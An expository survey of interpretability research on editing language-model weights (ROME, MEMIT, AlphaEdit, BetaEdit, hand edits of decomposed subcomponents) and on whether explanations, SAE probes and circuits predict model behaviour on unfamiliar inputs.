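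Take the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) again, and suppose the key (1, 1) should produce (5, 3) instead of (2, 3). If other keys have an average square of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, C has the rows (9, 0) and (0, 1). The read vectors below are scaled so that each gives 1 at the key:

| | Read vector | Shift at the key (1, 1) | Shift at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring C | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
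| Using C | (0.1, 0.9) | (3, 0) | (0.3, 0) |

Both edits insert the new value exactly, but the one that uses C changes the output for the common input (1, 0) only a fifth as much. On a question-answering dataset, ROME raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the edited statements from 22.2% to 99.8%.

Meng and colleagues also meant the edit as a test of their account. They argued that if they could insert a fact that carried over to paraphrases without affecting other subjects, this would show that they understood how the model stores facts.

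### Edits that work in the wrong place

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing identifies where to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J (6 billion parameters) predicts correctly and used ROME to replace each one at several different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so an increase from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 0.98.

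If tracing identified the best place to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in scores each factor explained:

| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
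| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. Scores therefore varied little, which makes their low correlations with the tracing results less surprising. But the edits also worked at layers where tracing showed little sign of the fact, and the result held for other editing methods, models and datasets. Hase and colleagues then designed a variant of the task closer to tracing, in which the edit has to restore the right answer after noise has corrupted the subject. Tracing helped predict success on this variant, but always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

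Some later work skips the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applies ROME at the layer a software library uses by default.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, offer an explanation of why an edit can work where the model doesn't store the fact. They studied patching along a direction, which copies one component of an activation from prompt A to prompt B:

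h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

where h_A and h_B are the activations and v has length 1. Suppose a layer has two hidden activations, and its down matrix reads only the second. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0), so the layer's output is 0 for both. Patching along (0.71, 0.71) changes B's activations to (0, 1), and the output becomes 1, a value that neither prompt produces normally.

The patch works by combining two unrelated directions. The first coordinate differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is the same for both prompts, so they call it dormant. Patching along the diagonal uses the difference in the first coordinate to activate the second. Copying A's whole activation to B would have revealed the problem, since the output would have stayed at 0.

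They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The prompts first mention two people, such as Mary and John, and end with a phrase like "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They trained a direction that seemed to carry the order of the two names, and patched it between prompts with opposite orders. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Values above 100% mean the preference reversed on average.

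| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches agree, which is good evidence that the model uses the direction found there. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, and patching everything strengthens the right answer slightly. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

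In GPT-2 XL, patching along certain directions made the model recall the wrong fact, such as the Colosseum's location for the Eiffel Tower. Again, the effect vanished without the disconnected part of the direction. For every such patch, there is provably a rank-one edit of the down matrix that has the same effect on the layer's output at that token. In the two-number example, the down matrix is (0, 1). Adding (−1, 0) gives (−1, 1), which changes B's output to 1, just as the patch did. The edit is permanent and also changes A's output, but in GPT-2 XL the edits and patches had almost the same effect on predictions.

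This could explain Hase and colleagues' result. A layer's hidden activations usually contain information about the subject because the residual stream does, even if the layer does nothing useful with it. A rank-one edit can connect that information to any output the later layers respond to, whether or not the layer stored the fact before the edit.

### Thousands of edits

A model that needs one correction usually needs many, and small side effects accumulate. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, inserts many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. *AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to prevent side effects by restricting the directions from which an edit can read. It collects the keys of facts to preserve in a matrix K_0 and constructs a projection P with

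P K_0 = 0

An edit of the form ΔP then leaves the output for each of those keys unchanged. In the earlier example, if (1, 0) is the only input to preserve, any edit that acts only on the component along (0, 1) is safe.

That example also shows the weakness, because the nearby input (1, 0.1) isn't protected. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that in practice the preserved keys use every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit treats the directions they use very little as free. Each edit therefore leaks a little, and over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B the leakage grew steadily and was often larger than MEMIT's.

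Their own method, BetaEdit, penalises this leakage and also avoids directions that earlier edits have used. They tested how often Llama 3 8B gave the new answer after a long series of single edits:

| Number of edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 96.8% |
| 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 73.2% |

BetaEdit lasts longest, but 10,000 edits still reduced the share of unrelated questions that the model answered correctly from 21.8% to 10.2%. The choice of key also matters. When Liu and colleagues protected earlier edits but took the key from the prompt's last token, the success rate after 300 edits was 54.7%, compared with 96.8% when they took it from the subject's last token. Prompts often end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys overlap and the edits interfere with each other.

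*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's main results at 2,000 edits, applied in batches of 100. Llama 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 99% of edited facts, but this fell to 49%, about chance, after 5,000 edits. It rose again to 69% after 10,000, and in GPT-J it recovered to 98%. Suresh and Hariharan can't explain the recovery. Over the 10,000 edits, Llama's score on a reading test fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, and it became worse at judging which requests to refuse. The edited models wrote incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, although a fault in the published code may be partly responsible.

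AlphaEdit also failed on Gemma 2 2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect it failed because Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, while the method assumes the output is added unchanged. If so, an edit can be exactly right for one matrix and still fail because of a nonlinearity just after it. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes later methods that extend the null-space approach and notes that they inherit the approximate projection and its leakage.

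Such edits can also be detectable. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the rank-one form of a ROME update can help identify the edited layer.

### Redirecting one subcomponent

ROME computes its read direction from activations and its write direction from the desired answer, so it doesn't require knowing what any existing piece of the matrix does. Bushnaq and colleagues tried the opposite approach, taking a subcomponent that VPD had already found and changing what it writes.

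They wanted their four-layer model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Changing what the model predicts after every colon wouldn't work, because colons have many other uses. But six subcomponents in the down matrix of layer 2 are active specifically on the first characters of emoticons, and weakly or not at all on the same characters elsewhere. The researchers chose one of these, number 2359. If it reads along r and writes along a, and w is the direction that raises the score for the token "o", the edited matrix is

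W' = W − (a + α w/‖w‖) r^T

The edit replaces the subcomponent's old write direction with −α w/‖w‖. The minus sign is needed because the subcomponent's activation, r · x, is negative on emoticons. If the activation is −2 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent adds 6 units along the direction for "o".

The edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon. To measure side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between the original and edited models separately for the 20 tokens on either side of each place where the subcomponent was important and for all tokens in the dataset where it wasn't.

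For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix, with either 10 or 947 examples. Each example was a token on which the subcomponent was important, together with the 20 tokens on either side. The training rewarded predicting "o" after that token and penalised changes to the predictions at the others. They then compared the trade-off between the probability of "o" and the side effects:

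| | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on other text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with 10 examples | Better than the hand edit | Worse than the hand edit |
| LoRA with 947 examples | Better than the hand edit | Better than the hand edit |

With few examples, LoRA did better than the hand edit only on the kind of text it had trained on, but with more it did better everywhere. The hand edit needed no examples of its own, although VPD had already processed billions of tokens to find the subcomponent. The LoRA adapters also benefited from that search, because their examples were selected using the subcomponent.

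Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They also used the first editing technique they tried. Writing directly along the direction for "o" does not account for layer 3, which comes after the edited matrix. A direction that interferes less with that layer might have fewer side effects. They think this kind of editing is most promising when labelled examples are hard to get or people need to understand the edit.

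### Removing background cues from an image model

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) edited CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without using any images to choose the edit. They applied SVD to the product of each attention head's value and output matrices, which gave 64 pieces per head. Because CLIP represents images and text in the same space, they could describe each piece's write direction as a combination of a few text concepts. One description, for example, combined "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". A language model then judged which pieces were relevant to a task, and the researchers changed the pieces' singular values.

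Their clearest result was on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds often don't match the birds' natural habitats. They set the singular values of all pieces about backgrounds to zero and compared this with two alternatives:

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Removing as many random pieces | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Removing whole heads, chosen from activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
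| Removing background pieces | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random edit lowered accuracy, so the descriptions identified pieces that mattered. But removing whole heads gave most of the improvement, and the finer split added only 0.9 points overall and 2.6 on the worst group.

Other edits of the same kind achieved much less. Removing pieces related to nudity and violence raised the model's success at returning safe images for unsafe text queries only from 29.3% to 29.5%, while a version of CLIP trained for safety reached 46.3%. Strengthening the pieces relevant to a classification task improved accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three datasets. These edits show that changing some singular vectors can usefully change the model's behavior, but the limits of SVD under superposition still apply, and unsafe content may not separate cleanly into pieces.

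### What a successful edit proves

The more an edit relies on the original computation, the more its success shows about that computation. ROME relies on the layer's input to distinguish the subject and on later layers to respond to the new value. Its success shows that both conditions hold, but not that the layer stored the old fact, because the edit would work just as well if it never had.

The emoticon edit tests more, because it uses a read direction that VPD found in the weights. Its success supports the claim that this subcomponent responds mainly to emoticons. It doesn't show what the subcomponent originally wrote, because the edit discards the original write direction. It would be useful to compare this edit with redirecting a neuron that is also active on emoticons. If that worked equally well, the edit would give no particular reason to prefer subcomponents to neurons.

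Removing or weakening an existing piece is usually a better test, because it adds no new output that could produce the result by itself. The Waterbirds edit and Christensen and Smith's removal of the directions linking Kobe Bryant to basketball are both tests of this kind. Even then, the piece may matter for a reason other than the one the explanation gives. Hase and colleagues add that a successful edit in the expected place doesn't show whether the same edit would work elsewhere, or whether edits work better where localisation is stronger. Answering these questions requires making edits in places where the explanation predicts they will fail.

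A failed edit is also ambiguous. Other pieces, like the other five emoticon subcomponents, may do the same job, or a later layer may rescale the change, as Suresh and Hariharan suspect happens in Gemma 2.

Predicting an edit's side effects is a stricter test of an explanation than producing the intended change. Many different edits can make a model output "Rome" instead of "Paris", and a LoRA adapter can do it without any explanation. But someone who knows what a component responds to and what later layers do with its output should be able to predict, before making the edit, which other texts it will affect and roughly by how much.

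## Can an explanation predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

An explanation can match a model closely on familiar inputs and still be wrong about unfamiliar ones. Explanations based on weights can also be unreliable, even though the weights determine what the model does on every input. Researchers have successfully predicted some behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, mostly in small models. Bushnaq and colleagues cite such predictions as one reason to decompose weights, but their experiments don't test whether VPD improves them.

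### Three neurons that agree on all the data

Suppose two inputs, x_1 and x_2, are equal in every example that anyone has observed. Three different neurons then have identical activations on all the data:

| Neuron | Weights | At (2, 2) | At (−1, −1) | At (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x_1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x_2) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU((x_1 + x_2)/2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

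We could tell the neurons apart by looking at their weights or by computing their gradients at (2, 2), since each neuron's gradient there is its list of weights. More examples with x_1 = x_2 wouldn't help.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. In the two-input case, adding c(x_1 − x_2) to any function leaves the observed outputs unchanged but changes the slope along (1, −1) by 2c, so the data are compatible with any slope in that direction. Their proof concerns changes researchers make to activations, but the same reasoning applies to a new input that moves the activations in a direction the old inputs never did.

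Gradients on familiar data aren't always enough either. If x_1 = x_2 throughout the familiar data, ReLU(x_1) and ReLU(x_1) + ReLU(x_1 − x_2 − 1) have the same outputs and gradients there, because the extra neuron always receives −1 and stays off. At (3, 0) the extra neuron turns on, and the two functions give 3 and 5. Only the extra neuron's weights reveal this difference on the familiar data.

Explanations are useful for predicting a model's behaviour when nobody knows which inputs will come up, or when there are too many to try. Otherwise, anyone who has the weights can run the model on the new input and see what it does.

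Activations can still help predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs despite this gap, because training makes some functions more likely than others. If x_1 always equals x_2, each training step changes a neuron's two weights by the same amount. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gradually removes any initial difference between them. The weights end up close to (0.5, 0.5), so 0.5 would be a good guess for the output at (1, 0).

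### Simplified models that stop matching

Trained transformers show the same kind of gap. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer transformer to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. Its first layer seems to compute each bracket's nesting depth, and its second layer uses this to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket. To explain the second layer, the researchers applied SVD to its queries and keys on training examples and kept only the strongest directions. They then ran the simplified model on new inputs.

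The simplified model with four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, but it often disagreed with the original on new arrangements, where the original was still almost perfect. With eight directions, the simplified model did poorly on some brackets nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. Someone who relied on the simplified model would therefore have underestimated the original's accuracy.

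A simplification that doesn't depend on data can also fail. A simplified model whose second layer attended only to its highest-scoring position still matched the original on new arrangements. On deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time, the simplified model did slightly better, so it overestimated the original's accuracy. An explanation that predicts behaviour on one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore fail on another.

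Friedman and colleagues also found gaps in a four-layer model of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for a head that seems to copy names from earlier in the text. With that head simplified, the model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java but on as few as 61% in the other languages. They saw no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

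These gaps may arise because a feature can matter a lot while varying little. Suppose one coordinate of a key is always 3 or −3 and another is always 0.5 or −0.5, each equally often. Keeping only the first preserves 97% of the variance but loses whatever the second represents. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that still identified an easy feature perfectly with only the two directions of greatest variance, but needed at least four to do better than chance on a hard one.

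### Probes made from SAE latents

Peng and colleagues' comparison showed that SAE latents depend partly on the SAE's training text. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined the practical effects when they tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The existing SAEs for this model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own conversations.

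The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. A linear probe used the whole residual stream at layer 20, while a sparse probe used only a few SAE latents. The unfamiliar test prompts came from different datasets. Some contained new jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's refusals. Others were harmless requests that quoted harmful text, such as asking the model to repeat it in capitals.

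Smith and colleagues scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data well. With about 20 latents, a sparse probe worked on new prompts of the familiar kind but was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. They had expected the sparse probe to generalise better than the linear one, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap between the two.

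They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. The table shows how much worse these did than linear probes on the real activations:

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the SAEs seem to have kept almost everything relevant to harmful intent. But the original SAE's loss was about 27 times larger on unfamiliar prompts, so a test using only familiar prompts would have missed most of the problem.

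Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried a wider range of tasks, including eight in which the test data differed in kind from the training data. Three changed the language, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder tests of grammar and logical entailment. On these eight tasks, logistic regression on Gemma 2 9B's activations generally did better than the SAE probes. The SAE probes' weakness wasn't limited to unfamiliar inputs, since they also gave no consistent advantage when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

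A readable description of a latent can lead to a wrong prediction. An automatic method described one latent as responding to mentions of living rooms, and in English the latent identified sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, the AUC fell to 0.64. When the phrase was translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The description fitted the examples but left out the latent's dependence on language.

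Using the descriptions to select latents improved the probes only a little. For three tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank latents by how relevant their descriptions seemed, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, far less than the original drop. They concluded that the main problem was relevant latents that didn't generalise, rather than irrelevant ones.

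### What the probing results leave open

How much these experiments show about SAEs as explanations is debatable. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than linear ones. The experiments mainly test whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, and Marks saw no strong reason to expect this. Smith and colleagues came to share some of this doubt. They also note that they used SAE latents to find and remove accidental differences between their datasets, such as questions appearing only among the harmless prompts. Removing these differences probably helped the linear probe too.

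Another participant in the discussion raised the more basic problem that the probes had to match people's definition of harmful intent, while the model may use a slightly different concept. An SAE that had found the model's own concept could then do badly on the test. The participant suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it.

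These objections apply less to the probes trained on reconstructions, which could use every direction and still did worse. Their worse results show that the SAEs lost information from the model's activations, but not that the model uses this information.

### Circuits on new versions of a task

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They used GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One task listed several objects and the box that held each, and the model had to name the object in a given box. They varied the wording, complexity or subject matter. They kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit and measured faithfulness as described earlier.

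In 43 of 136 pairs of task versions, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. These totals mostly reflect the box task, which supplied 101 of the pairs. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, in all nine pairs from a task of continuing repeated sequences, both circuits worked on the other version.

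Rai and colleagues take these failures as evidence that models use different mechanisms for different versions of a task. A model might instead use the same mechanism throughout, with the circuit missing the parts that the original prompts didn't require. Either way, we can't tell from the circuit how far to trust it on new prompts.

They also looked for a single circuit on a mixture of two unrelated tasks. The table shows faithfulness in Llama 3.1 8B:

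| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works on both tasks, but nearly all its connections come from the two separate circuits. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful only because the prompts covered both cases, without being one general mechanism.

Circuits that depend less on individual examples seem to generalise better. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) repeats the search for a circuit many times, each time deleting a random subset of the dataset, and keeps only the components that nearly every search selects. For example, each search might delete 80% of the examples, and a component might appear in over 95% of the resulting circuits. If two examples are then changed, each search has a 64% chance of deleting both, in which case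 the change doesn't affect it. The component's frequency can therefore fall by at most 36 percentage points, which leaves it above 59%, so most searches will still select it.

On unfamiliar images, such circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. But the guarantee covers only small changes to the dataset. If every photograph of a crocodile shows it on land, a neuron that responds to land could easily pass the test. Similarly, when x_1 = x_2 in every example, deleting examples wouldn't reveal that the two inputs can differ.

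The circuit with the highest faithfulness score does not always do best on new prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits from four search methods. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that scored higher on a standard faithfulness measure did worse on new prompts. For one method, this rose from 24% to 46%, close to chance, when the researchers replaced the ablated activations with averages instead of values from other prompts. The new prompts were not necessarily different in kind from the original ones, so the error rate could be higher on prompts of an unfamiliar kind.

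Similar tests of transcoders and attribution graphs seem to be lacking. Olah's memorising transcoder is a reason to expect some failures, but it was a toy model. An attribution graph does not directly predict the model's behaviour on a second prompt.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

The clearest success comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also come after a matching opening one. Training included no strings like "())(()", which satisfies the counting rule with three brackets of each kind but breaks the nesting rule because its second closing bracket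 has no earlier opening one to match.

All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they behaved differently on unfamiliar ones. The researchers looked for heads whose attention on familiar strings distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. Attention patterns also predicted which rule held-out models followed, and were better predictors than settings such as the number of layers were on their own. A similar approach worked for 79 models that turn English statements into questions.

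The heads that predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule didn't always help it do so. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to attend equally to every earlier position, models with one type of head followed the rule less often, as expected, but models with another type followed it more often. The second type predicted the rule just as well but seems to interfere with it. So an inaccurate account of a mechanism can still support a correct prediction if the pattern it relies on tends to accompany the behaviour.

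The effect of ablation on familiar inputs poorly predicted its effect on unfamiliar ones. Equalising the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar strings, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Some one-layer models accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that the models suppress it on familiar inputs.

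This method needs many models whose behaviour on the unfamiliar inputs is already known, so that researchers can learn which patterns go with which rule. Nobody has hundreds of comparable copies of a leading language model. Li and colleagues also knew in advance which two rules to look for.

### Does splitting the weights help?

Transcoders differ from the model in functional form, which makes editing harder. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this mismatch also makes it harder to predict what the model will do on a different kind of data. This is plausible, and VPD's pieces avoid the mismatch. But the pieces VPD finds, and when they count as needed, still depend on data.

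The neuron ReLU(x_1) shows how this can go wrong. Its weights can stay in one piece, (1, 0), or we can split them as

(1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5)

If x_1 = x_2 in all the data, the second piece always contributes zero, so it counts as unneeded. Both splits add up exactly, require at most one piece per input and pass the any-combination test on this data, so VPD's losses give no reason to prefer either. At (1, 0), the two pieces together correctly give 1, but someone who had discarded the second piece would predict 0.5.

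The causal importance function might flag the second piece at (1, 0), but it is a trained network and could also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The hidden shortcut in Li and colleagues' one-layer models would be a hard case, because a function trained on familiar strings might never mark the shortcut's weights as needed. Exact sums still have an advantage, because whatever the explanation omits is still part of the weights, where researchers who later find a failure can look for the cause. A transcoder's error term is only the difference between its output and the layer's.

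Descriptions of weights can fail in the same way as descriptions of latents. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested short rules for single weights in Pythia-70M. Fewer than half as many weights passed on new text of the same kind as on the text used to write the rules. A label such as "responds to emoticons" also comes from examples, even when it describes part of a weight matrix.

Some explanations have led to correct predictions. For example, Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit implied that long lists would cause mistakes. Accounts based on activations have had similar successes. Li and colleagues cite a study that used attention patterns to predict a specific way to mislead a model. They cite another in which features that affected a model's answers on familiar data predicted its errors on unfamiliar data better than features that didn't. So there is no clear evidence yet that either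 kind of account predicts better.

### How to test predictions fairly

A fair test would start with inputs for which competing explanations predict different behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model that might use either gender directly or a person's profession as a stand-in for it. Both explanations can be reproducible on familiar data, so researchers need unfamiliar cases where the two explanations predict different translations.

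The researchers should write down their predictions, with probabilities, before anyone runs the model on the new inputs. Otherwise they could too easily find a latent or subcomponent afterwards that seems to explain the result. They should predict what the model will do, even if they expect it to be wrong. They also shouldn't run the full sum of the model's pieces on the new inputs while making predictions, since that would give them the model's output without using the explanation.

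The most important comparison is with forecasters who see only the model's inputs and outputs on familiar data. If the model behaves as usual on 90 of 100 unfamiliar prompts, someone who always predicts "no change" will be right 90% of the time, so an explanation with the same score is no more accurate than that guess. The test should therefore also report how many of the ten changes each forecaster predicted and how many false alarms they raised.

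Li and colleagues' experiment comes close to this standard. Their models behaved almost identically on familiar strings, so it was hard to tell them apart by behaviour alone. A similar test comparing weight-based and activation-based methods should be feasible on the four-layer language model, for which Bushnaq and colleagues have already trained both VPD and transcoders. Separate teams, given the same text and the same amount of time, could each use one method to predict how the model will handle several kinds of text that neither method was fitted on.
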